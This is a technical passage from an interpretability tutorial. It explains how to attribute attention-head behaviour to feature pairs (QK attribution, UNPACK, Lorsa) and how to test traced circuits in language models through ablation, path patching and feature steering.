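4. Rank the tokens and error nodes by their entries in that row, and check the signed edges to see which of them raise the feature's activation.

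Someone writing their own code can skip the outputs and start from the feature. Hanna and colleagues explain that one backward pass from a feature's input gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that input. The code can then repeat this for the most influential of those nodes until it reaches the tokens. For a feature that hardly affects the next token, this avoids computing a large graph that is mostly unrelated to it.

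## Tracing why a head attended to a token

With frozen attention weights, the path search and the attribution graph can show what a head copied from an earlier position, but not why the head read that position instead of another. This matters because an earlier token can affect a head's output in three ways:

- **As a value.** The head copies information about the token to the current position.
- **Through a key.** The token changes the stream at the position being read, which makes that position a better or worse match for the head.
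- **Through a query.** The token changes the stream at the current position, and with it what counts as a match.

Paths through the OV matrix contain only the value contributions, leaving out those from queries and keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) gives an example where the missing contributions matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier kind of attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" token straight to the output. That edge is correct, but it omits both occurrences of "Aunt", which are the reason the model copied "Sally" rather than another word.

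### An example with two names

Take the made-up prompt "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Then Aunt", and suppose that one head at the last position divides its attention between "Sally" and "Bob". An earlier head has already written a "follows Aunt" feature at "Sally". Before the softmax, each position gets a score, and here two pairs of features contribute to it:

| Feature at the last "Aunt" | Feature at the name | Score for "Sally" | Score for "Bob" |
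| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "current token is Aunt" | "follows Aunt" | 2 | 0 |
| "a name comes next" | "name" | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **1** |

The softmax turns scores of 3 and 1 into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the head would add 10 to a "say Sally" feature if it attended only to "Sally", and nothing if it attended only to "Bob". With these weights, it adds 8.8. A trace with frozen attention attributes all 8.8 to the "Sally" token and nothing to either "Aunt".

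Without the "follows Aunt" feature, both scores would be 1, the attention would split evenly, and the head would add only 5. So 3.8 of the 8.8 depends on the first "Aunt". Removing the "current token is Aunt" feature would also lower the head's contribution by 3.8, because the 2 extra points of score require both features. Adding the two reductions would therefore count the same effect twice.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

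The table of pairs comes from simple algebra. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a head's score for reading position $s$ from position $t$ is

$$S_{t,s} = x_t^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_s$$

where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the normalised streams and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The score is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in each stream when the other is held fixed. Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream, so each stream is a sum of active features plus a bias and an error. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder vector $f_i$, multiplying out the two sums gives

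$$S_{t,s} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{(t)}\, a_j^{(s)} \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Kamath and colleagues call this *QK attribution*. With 50 active features, a bias and an error at each position, the score is exactly the sum of $52 \times 52 = 2{,}704$ terms. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, like the connection between two transcoder features, except in the many recent models that use *rotary position embeddings*. These rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the factor also depends on the distance between the two positions.

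Once a pair stands out, the trace can continue from each member. In the example, an ordinary path search from "follows Aunt" at the position of "Sally" would lead back through an earlier head to the first "Aunt". The trace can also continue without a chosen pair. If the query side is held fixed, the score is the dot product of $W_{QK}^{\top} x_t$ with the stream at $s$, so this vector plays the same role as a pullback. To trace the query side, the key side is held fixed instead, and the corresponding vector is $W_{QK}\, x_s$.

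### Rivals for attention

A score is still one step away from an attention weight, because the softmax compares the scores of all positions. Let $A_s$ be the attention weight of position $s$, and let $u_s$ be what the head would add to the target feature if it attended only to $s$. The head's contribution is $\sum_s A_s u_s$, and its slope with respect to the score of one position $r$ is

$$A_r \left(u_r - \sum_s A_s u_s\right)$$

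Raising a position's score therefore helps the target only if attending to that position contributes more to the target than the head's current average. In the example, the target's slope with respect to the score is about $+1.05$ for "Sally" and $-1.05$ for "Bob". A token that lowers Bob's score a little helps "say Sally" as much as one that raises Sally's score by the same amount, but a list of the pairs that produce Sally's score would omit it.

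Some pairs in the list don't affect which position the head chooses. The "a name comes next" feature adds 1 to Sally's score, but removing it would leave the attention weights unchanged, because it also adds 1 to Bob's. To explain why a head chose one position over another, we should also compute the pairs for the main competing positions and subtract their contributions.

Using the softmax's slope to fold all this into one gradient often fails, because the slope is nearly zero when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. If a single pair gives "Sally" a lead of 6 points, the attention weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. Multiplying the slope by the score gives a predicted drop of 0.015 if the pair is removed, but the weight would actually fall by almost 0.5.

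Kamath and colleagues compute both positive and negative attributions at every position, so their method includes the information about rivals. But they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so they look for them by hand. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which traced only positive contributions to attention scores, reports that a few strongly negative terms often help determine when a head does not fire.

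### Which head carried the edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered for the feature under study. An edge in an attribution graph combines the effects of every head and chain of heads between its two features, so it doesn't show which heads mattered, and the chains quickly become too numerous to list.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side, but never through one head after another. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $v_s$, and a target feature with $a_t$ and $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

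$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, v_s\right) A^{(h)}_{t,s}$$

This is the head's *loading* on the edge. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP layer or directly along the residual stream. In practice, an analyst picks an edge, sorts the heads by loading, and reads the QK attributions of the top few.

The drawback is that the graph uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so links through MLP layers are again slopes that hold for only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

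### What the pairs explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads first carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally". First-name features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side drove this attention. A different, small set of heads then carried "Sally" to the last position. Their QK attributions suggested two overlapping rules, one that matches any name and one that matches names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

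Several pairs of features can contribute to a head's attention at once. For example, the model completes "Aunt Mary Sue ... Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Independently, "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides interacted with each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little.

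In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the older graph had an edge from the letter B to the answer "B", which explains little. The QK attributions showed that the heads reading option B responded to "correct answer" features on its tokens, and responded more strongly when features at the final position indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Tracing the "correct answer" features themselves was less successful. They seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

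The best argument for separating the heads comes from an example where the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both versions, similar "banana" features feed the features that lead to the answer, so a graph that merges all heads can't explain the difference. Separating the heads shows that one group carries the edge from the "banana" features when the prompt has "yellow", and another group carries it when the prompt has "red". Yellow and banana features together raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while red and banana features do the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

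These are selected cases in one model, and Kamath and colleagues call them first attempts. They label each head by what it does on the prompt under study and don't expect the label to hold elsewhere. They also leave open how position affects attention, for example how the model would choose the most recent of several aunts.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a follow-up tool to test some of these heads on ordinary text. None of the texts where the multiple-choice head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have a broader role, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions for single examples gave the expected pair of features each time. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from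 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions had not revealed.

### When the attended token is only a container

QK attributions also help when a position's residual stream holds information about other tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The top feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side, which suggests that the position of "a" held information about Zambia from elsewhere in the text.

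They searched for a head that could have written the feature there and found an earlier one that attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambia features at "a". The later head's attention to "a" therefore traced back to "chikumbuso". An ordinary OV trace from "Ivory" would have reached "a", but it would have continued to "chikumbuso" only if the later head had also copied the Zambia features.

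The head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit the rest of the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. However, substituting each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of only 0.27, so the mismatch explains at most part of the 0.87.

### Following keys, queries and values in one trace

The methods so far alternate between tracing what a head copied and explaining where it attended. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, combine the two in one backward pass that needs no SAEs or transcoders. They call their method UNPACK. It starts from the observation that attention and MLP layers both compute something of the form $\phi(S)\,U$, in which scores $S$ pass through a function $\phi$ and then weight a set of vectors $U$:

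| | Attention head | MLP layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores $S$ | Match between the query and each position's key | Input to each neuron |
| Function $\phi$ | Softmax | GELU or ReLU |
| Vectors $U$ | What the head would copy from each position | What each neuron writes |

In both cases the scores are sums over the earlier components that wrote to the stream, so the same procedure can divide credit among those components. In its fullest version, it works like this:

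1. Give each head, MLP layer and embedding at the final position a starting credit, equal to the amount it adds directly to the output score of interest.
2. At a head, divide its credit among the positions it read, according to how much each one contributed to the head's output along a chosen direction.
3. Split each position's credit into three equal parts. The key part goes to the components that wrote to that position, in proportion to what they added to the attention score. The value part goes to the same components, in proportion to what the head copied from them. The query part goes to the components that wrote to the position where the head is, again in proportion to what they added to the score.
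4. At an MLP layer, divide the credit among the neurons, and then among the components that supplied each neuron's input.
5. Repeat until all the credit has reached token embeddings or become too small to follow.

Each route has a sign, and it has a label (key, query or value) at every head it crosses. A token's score is the sum of the credit that arrives at its position. The recursion can also start from a component inside the model. Chen and colleagues start it from attention heads, and the same steps should work for a feature's encoder vector.

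In the "Sally" example, the head's contribution of 8.8 would split into three parts of 2.94 each. The value part would go to what the head copied from "Sally". The key part would give 1.96 to "follows Aunt" and 0.98 to "name", and the query part would split in the same ratio between the two features at the last "Aunt". Both "Aunt" tokens would then receive credit.

Splitting the credit into thirds is a convention, though, so the amounts don't measure the effect of removing a feature. Removing "follows Aunt" would lower the total by 3.8, not 1.96. The "a name comes next" feature gets 0.98, although removing it would change nothing. The recursion divides the chosen position's score without comparing it with the scores of competing positions, a limitation it shares with a list of QK attributions.

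At an MLP neuron, UNPACK uses the ratio of the neuron's output to its input instead of the slope. Multiplying this ratio by the input gives the output, so the method doesn't need the correction term that a GELU's slope requires. The method is cruder at attention heads. As described in the appendix, it passes credit back through a head without changing the chosen direction, whereas a pullback would change the direction to match what the head copies.

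### Credit that nearly cancels

Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions becomes unstable when the contributions almost cancel. If two inputs contribute $+6$ and $-5.5$, their sum is 0.5, so they would receive 12 and $-11$ times the parent's credit. Over several layers, the credit values can become extremely large.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep the size of the denominator at or above a fraction $\beta$ of the sum of absolute values. With their setting of $\beta = 0.8$, the denominator in this example is $0.8 \times 11.5 = 9.2$, and the shares are 0.65 and $-0.60$. These shares are reasonable in size but add up to only 0.05, so about 95% of the parent's credit is lost at this step, and the sum rule for ordinary attributions no longer holds.

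The results depend on this floor. In a check on ten prompts, the ranking of the important names was stable for every $\beta$ from 0.2 to 2, but the average share of credit for the correct name rose from 22% to 42% over that range. With no floor, that share was about zero. The order of the tokens is therefore more trustworthy than their percentages.

### Results on indirect object identification

The test task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete text like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". The task suits this method because much of the known mechanism in GPT2-small works through queries and keys. Some heads detect that "Bob" has occurred twice. *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of *name mover heads*, which then copy "Alice" instead of "Bob".

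On 100 prompts in GPT2-small, the best version of UNPACK gave "Alice" the highest score 97% of the time, while the matching version that followed only keys did so 21% of the time. None of the six versions followed only values, so the comparison doesn't show how much the key and query branches add to an ordinary OV trace. Such a trace might also have done well, since the model produces "Alice" by copying it.

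A second test separates copying from the rest of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues asked how much credit each occurrence of "Bob" gets for the model's score for "Bob" relative to "Alice". They compared this with sentences containing three different names, where no name repeats:

| Position and the name being scored | Share of positive credit |
| --- | --- |
| Unrepeated name, scored for itself | 23.9% |
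| Unrepeated name, scored for a different name | 8.7% |
| First "Bob", scored for "Bob" | 22.2% |
| Second "Bob", scored for "Bob" | 7.3% |

The first "Bob" gets about as much credit for "Bob" as a name normally gets for itself, while the second gets about as much as an unrelated name would. This matches the known mechanism, in which the repetition triggers the suppression. The gap had the same sign in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ranged from 25 to 81 percentage points. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, "Alice" also had the highest score on every prompt.

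The labelled paths also agreed with the known circuit. When the recursion started from a name mover head and followed queries, the top-ranked earlier head was typically an S-inhibition head. When it started from an S-inhibition head and followed values, heads that detect repetition ranked highest, with median ranks of 1 and 2. Heads that copy information from the previous token had a median rank of 3 among the key inputs to induction heads.

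The researchers used some knowledge of the answer to produce these rankings, because they chose the branch that the earlier study had identified and counted only attention heads above layer 0. Without such filters, MLP layers and early heads get large scores just because so many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues say that finding a ranking that works without a hypothesis is still an open problem. Leaving out the MLP layers altogether would be risky. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced induction in a small two-layer model and found that the relevant queries, keys and values ran mainly through an MLP layer, although induction doesn't require one.

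UNPACK's main drawback for tracing features is that its paths consist of heads and whole MLP layers. The paths show which token mattered and whether it acted as a key, query or value, but not which concept the model was matching. QK attributions identify the concepts, but they require training SAEs.

### Are heads the right units?

This analysis treats a head as one unit with one job, which is often wrong. Luger and colleagues found that the head for split years also joins the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. A job may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call *attention superposition*. Each head's attention pattern then explains only part of the behaviour, and can mislead because the head also does other things.

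One response is to learn a large set of sparse, readable parts for attention, as transcoders do for MLP layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first tried to train a wide attention layer to imitate the original, but ran into training problems they couldn't solve. They had more success with *multitoken transcoders*, in which each feature has an encoder at the source position, a decoder at the destination, and a fixed mixture of the model's own heads that carries it between them.

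In multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model, many features had clear attention patterns. Restricting each feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy and made the features harder to interpret, which is decent evidence for attention superposition. However, multitoken transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, so they can show that a feature moved from one token to another but not why.

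### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a full replacement for the attention layer to work. Their *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa) has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For each token, only the most active few contribute to the output. A small head's activation at position $t$ is

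$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

so each earlier position has its own term in the sum, and a reader can see at once which positions drove the head. The attention weights come from new query and key matrices, which groups of small heads share.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
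| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query and key circuits | 96 | 256 |

One of the Pythia heads performs induction only for the word "you". When the current token is "thank", for example, the head attends to a "you" that followed an earlier "thank" and promotes "you" as the next token. Two ordinary heads contribute almost equally to this behavior. In Llama, three Lorsa heads respond to the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

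In automated tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, with higher scores in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and no significant difference in 15. He et al. estimate that about a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to a function spread over several ordinary heads. Luger et al. say they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. As evidence, they want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear across several. The "you" head doesn't meet that standard, since both ordinary heads behind it already perform induction.

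A bigger concern for tracing is that Lorsa learns its own attention patterns and is trained only to produce a matching output. It could attend to the right token for a different reason than the model does, and the explanation would then describe Lorsa instead of the model. Its design also splits general copying into many heads, one for each thing copied.

### Replacing attention and MLP layers together

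Neuronpedia can now draw attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoder features with Lorsa heads, which serve as the attention nodes. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced this combination in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, using OpenMOSS's name for it, *complete replacement models*. Clicking an attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The same graph therefore shows which feature the head copied and why. The announcement includes no accuracy measurements, and errors in the attention replacement now add to those of the transcoders.

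*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes the model's weights instead of imitating its layers. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favours decompositions in which most pieces can be switched off on any given token without changing the output. The method treats attention and MLP matrices alike, and a single piece can span several heads.

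The four-layer model has 67 million parameters and uses about 205 of its nearly 10,000 active pieces per token. As in QK attribution, multiplying out the query and key matrices gives a sum over pairs, but here each pair consists of a query piece and a key piece of the weights. The second attention layer has only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so its 720 pairs can be inspected by hand. One query piece responds to forms of "to be", and one key piece responds to words like "there" and "it" that often come before them.

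With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. A harder test is to search for the most damaging way to switch the supposedly unnecessary pieces partly on. The decomposition was moderately robust after 20 steps of this search but failed completely by 160. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they haven't settled how robust a faithful decomposition should be. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model of the size that Kamath and colleagues studied.

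## Testing a traced path by intervention

An attribution is one component's share of a sum the model has already computed. To test a causal claim about what would happen if that component were different, we have to run the model again, because the change can also alter later attention weights, LayerNorm scales and the set of active features.

Attributions and experiments also use different baselines. If a component writes the vector $c$ and the target reads the direction $v$, the attribution $v \cdot c$ compares the actual run with one where the component writes nothing. Most experiments make the component write something else, $\tilde{c}$, and the trace then predicts a change of

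$$v \cdot \tilde{c} - v \cdot c$$

Suppose an opening parenthesis contributes 2 to the citation feature, and a square bracket in its place would contribute 1.9. Replacing the parenthesis with the bracket should then lower the activation by only 0.1, so a drop that small would agree with the trace. It is best to trace both prompts and write down the predicted difference before running the test.

### Changing a token

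The simplest test is to compare the feature's activation on a minimal pair of prompts. For the citation feature, one could replace "1969" with an ordinary one-token word. If the trace predicts a large drop and the activation barely changes, either the trace is wrong about that token or something else compensates for the replacement. It also counts against a trace if a token with hardly any attribution matters a lot, as "was" did for the "caught" feature.

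The replacement determines what the test can detect. Changing "1969" to "1970" shows whether the particular year matters, but not whether the feature needs a year at all. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with a prompt about the Louvre reveals the parts of the model that process the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian version reveals those that process the language.

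In 2024, a research team tested its traces with token changes and other interventions in five case studies. The models were the one-layer GELU-1L and the two-layer GELU-2L, both with eight attention heads per layer. The features came from SAEs on the MLP layers, so the team used slopes to trace through each MLP.

One GELU-1L feature activates on "is" after "it", often with punctuation before that. The trace led through head 0 to the preceding "It", and the top three tokens in the de-embedding through that head were all variants of "it". Head 1 was harder to understand. It contributed a little from punctuation on real text, but its top de-embedding tokens were fragments like "stitial" and "undes". The team tried some of them in front of "it is":

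| Prompt | Feature's activation |
| --- | --- |
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| "undes it is" | 1.626 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |

The fragments raise the activation compared with "then", so the strange predictions were partly right. But a comma raises it more, and head 1's top 20 tokens included no punctuation. The full stop ranked only 9,097th, although adding one before "It is" raised the activation from 1.820 to 1.903. Changing a token in the prompt also changes it for every head, so these tests can't show that head 1 was responsible.

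Other predictions failed completely. A GELU-2L feature responds to the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': 'John'}. With the expected token before the quotation mark, the feature's activation was 4.535. When that token was replaced with "Î", the top-ranked token for the head that mattered most, the feature didn't activate.

### Replacing one head's output

*Resample ablation* is a form of activation patching that replaces one head's output with the same head's output on a second prompt. For the citation feature, one could patch head 6 of layer 5, which carried the year, using a second prompt that has a semicolon at the same position but no year. If the feature's activation drops much less than the trace predicted, or if patching heads with low attributions causes similar drops, the trace is probably wrong about which heads matter. Even a large drop doesn't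 identify the source position, because a head's output mixes information from every position it attends to.

In the case studies, attribution and ablation gave the most clearly different results for a GELU-1L feature that activates on "'t" in words like "doesn't". On one example, all the tokens except the start-of-text marker contributed a total of only 0.34 through attention, so attention seemed unimportant. But when the researchers replaced the attention layer's output with its output at a token where the feature was inactive, the activation changed by 1.12. They concluded that linearization was misleading in this case, and suggested that the replacement captures nonlinear effects in the MLP that a linear approximation misses.

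That may not be the whole explanation, because the two numbers also have different baselines. If attention contributed 0.34 on the first prompt and −0.78 on the second, the swap would change the activation by 1.12 even in a perfectly linear model. The 0.34 also excludes the start-of-text marker, while the swap replaced everything. Tracing the second prompt would help separate these explanations.

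A broader comparison was more favourable to attribution. For each feature, the team took the 200 strongest examples and another 200 from the whole range of activations. They set the token embedding or an attention layer's output to zero and compared the change in activation with the attribution. They did this both with the exact LayerNorm gradient and with a frozen scale:

| Feature | Agreement with zero ablation | Effect of freezing LayerNorm |
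| --- | --- | --- |
| An opening parenthesis and quotation mark | Strong, even on weaker examples | Little difference |
| "it is" | Strong with the exact gradient | Attribution stopped working |
| "'t" | Good with the exact gradient | Noticeably worse |
| Theological "is" | Weaker, but still decent | Better on the full range |
| Dictionary value (GELU-2L) | Decent on the strongest examples, much worse on the full range | Somewhat better on the strongest examples |

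Transcoder traces also freeze the LayerNorm scale, so the mixed results in the last column are a concern. The team thinks LayerNorm causes more trouble in small models, where a single token makes up a large part of the residual stream, but they still recommend freezing it. The poor results on weaker GELU-2L examples are less of a concern for transcoders because their links are the same on every prompt.

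The theological "is" feature seems to get most of its context through head 4. The feature activates on "is", and occasionally on other forms of "to be", in passages about theology or politics. Head 0 mostly reads the "is" itself. Head 4 contributed from "ism", "spirit" and "Plato" in different examples, and its top de-embedding tokens included "mythology", "soul" and "Divine". This evidence comes only from attributions and weights. The ablation test removed the whole attention layer, so it couldn't isolate head 4's effect. Replacing head 4's output with its output on unrelated text, such as a recipe, would test that effect directly.

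### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. *Path patching* limits the change to one of those components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same without path patching. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B also reads from A and amplifies or dampens the effect. Replacing A changes C in both structures, but patching only the direct path from A to C changes C only in the second.

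Comparing two interventions can show that a trace has the right head but the wrong route. Suppose that, in the trace, a head feeds the citation feature directly. If replacing the head's output for the whole model changes the feature's activation a lot, but replacing it only in the feature's input changes it very little, then the head's influence must pass through components between the two.

Some path patching tests can hardly fail, so they mostly check the code. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream linearly, so patching a head's direct link to it must change the feature's input by the predicted amount, apart from the LayerNorm scale. Testing longer paths is more informative. For example, one could change "1969" only in what head 6 of layer 5 reads, let the head recompute its attention weights, and pass the result only to the citation feature. If the effect is much larger than the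 attribution predicts, the year probably also affects where the head attends.

The GELU-2L case study tested the direct path from the token embedding to the second MLP layer in this way. The slope gave odd tokens such as "corro" and "VERY" higher scores than the quotation mark that actually activates the feature. Swapping in "corro" on that path alone raised the activation slightly, by 0.108. For "VERY", the researchers moved the path's input gradually from the original token's embedding to that of "VERY". The activation rose at first, as the slope predicted, but then levelled off and fell. The slope correctly predicted the effect of a small step towards "VERY", but not the effect of replacing the token entirely.

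### Suppressing or boosting a feature

To test a feature in the middle of a path, one can change its activation and add that change, multiplied by the feature's decoder vector, to the MLP layer's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the effects come from the original model, even though the features belong to the transcoder. The test therefore also checks whether the transcoder describes something the model uses.

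Suppressing a feature on the path should weaken the features after it as well as the target. If the target's activation drops but the next feature's doesn't, the influence took a different route. The test needs a control because any large disturbance might switch off a feature that rarely activates. Suppressing random features with similar activations and decoder lengths should have a much smaller effect.

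Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The switch to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the drop in "Austin", since random damage would be unlikely to produce that specific answer. The second most likely token was "San", at 11%, which may mean that the boosted features also promote Californian cities in general.

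Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on groups of related features, usually multiplying their activations by −1. On "36+59=", their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. But suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

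Their method computes the altered MLP outputs once, holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and lets later MLP layers respond normally. The attention weights keep their original values. The tests confirm direct links almost automatically, because a direct link is just the earlier feature's effect on the later one through fixed weights. If a graph contains the path A → B → C, suppressing A therefore mainly tests its effect on C, not B. Because attention stays frozen, such tests can't detect a feature that works by changing where heads attend.

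The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. In the acronym example, multiplying the features for adding an "A" to the acronym by −1 hardly affected the output, but multiplying them by −5 changed it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. However, a transcoder feature's activation can't be negative, so a factor of −5 puts the model in a state that the feature could never produce. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes positive results more likely.

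### How well the predictions hold up

To go beyond selected examples, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts and removed each feature in turn. They compared the resulting changes in later features with the graphs' influence scores and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs were therefore fairly good at ranking which features would change most, but both measures ignore signs, so the result doesn't show that the graphs predicted the direction of change. Some of the agreement also comes from direct links, which these tests could hardly have contradicted.

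In a similar test on the model's output, the influence score over all paths predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports adding up indirect paths instead of looking only at the last step.

Agreement gets worse with distance. The researchers made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes, and then compared how the two models' internal states changed:

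| | One layer later | Several layers later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Gradually worse |
| Size | Normalised squared error of about 0.4 | Can be very wrong, especially with larger transcoders |

A change with the best possible length but a cosine similarity of 0.8 would still have a squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. So after one layer, nearly all the error is probably in the direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes become inaccurate later because the original model rescales its stream after each change, while the local replacement model keeps the old scales. For a path that crosses many layers, the ranking of tokens is therefore more reliable than their exact contributions. Ordinary transcoders gave similar results, though their error was smaller after one layer and grew slightly faster after that.

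Outside language, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compared gradient-based attributions with the effects of shifting each numerical input by one standard deviation. The attributions and effects were highly correlated, and they agreed more closely when the relationships in the data were linear. This is encouraging, but a token can't be shifted by one standard deviation, and the "VERY" example shows why that difference matters.

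*DifFRACT* compares features chosen from an image generator's attribution graph with a useful baseline, features chosen only because they tend to be active together. Both sets are used to correct the colour a model usually gives an object. In SD3.5-medium, intervening on the graph's features corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often, but it still destroyed about a third of the objects.

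A more demanding test keeps the traced components and replaces everything else. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this standard to the work of Marks and colleagues, who traced circuits for subject–verb agreement. Circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M when everything outside them was set to its average value. But the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 means matching the full model. So a set of features may not be enough to produce the behaviour, even if each one passes its own test.

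### Unnatural inputs

An intervention can also have an effect because it puts the model in a state that doesn't normally occur. Setting a head's output to zero is a common example, because zero is an arbitrary value for the model. The head might write a large constant vector on every prompt that later layers depend on. Removing that vector would disrupt the target feature's activation even if the head carried no information about the earlier tokens.

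Using the head's average output avoids this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer outputs from a second prompt, which tend to be more natural and let the researcher control what changes. The combination can still be unnatural, because the head's output comes from one prompt while the rest of the model processes another. Repeating the test with several different second prompts helps show whether the result depends on one odd combination.

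### Components that compensate

An intervention can also have little effect even when the component matters. Researchers have found *backup heads*, which do little on a normal run but take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 10 to an output score, removing it would lower the score by only 3. This figure is for effects on the model's output, so it may differ for features inside the model.

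To detect this, one can remove the head twice, first with all later components held at their original values and then with them allowed to change. If the target drops by 10 in the first run and by 3 in the second, later components made up the other 7. The small drop in the second run doesn't refute the trace, because the head did supply 10 on the original prompt, but it does show that the feature doesn't depend on this head alone.

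### Two causes, either of which is enough

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes backups from *overdetermination*, where two causes act at the same time and either alone would have been enough. A test that removes one cause at a time will then miss both.

Two small functions show the difference between needing either of two signals and needing both. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if a signal is present and 0 if it isn't:

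| | Either is enough: $1 - \max(0,\, 1-a-b)$ | Both are needed: $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Start with neither and restore $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution of $a$ when both are present | 0 | 1 |

In the first column, the signals get zero attribution because the ReLU is off when both are present. The constant 1 gets all the credit, although removing both signals would bring the output down to 0. Attribution and single removals therefore agree, but both fail to identify the signals as the cause.

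This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering both directions of patching. *Noising* starts from the original prompt and replaces one component with its value from a changed prompt. *Denoising* starts from the changed prompt and restores one original component. Noising finds both signals in the second column but neither in the first, while denoising does the reverse.

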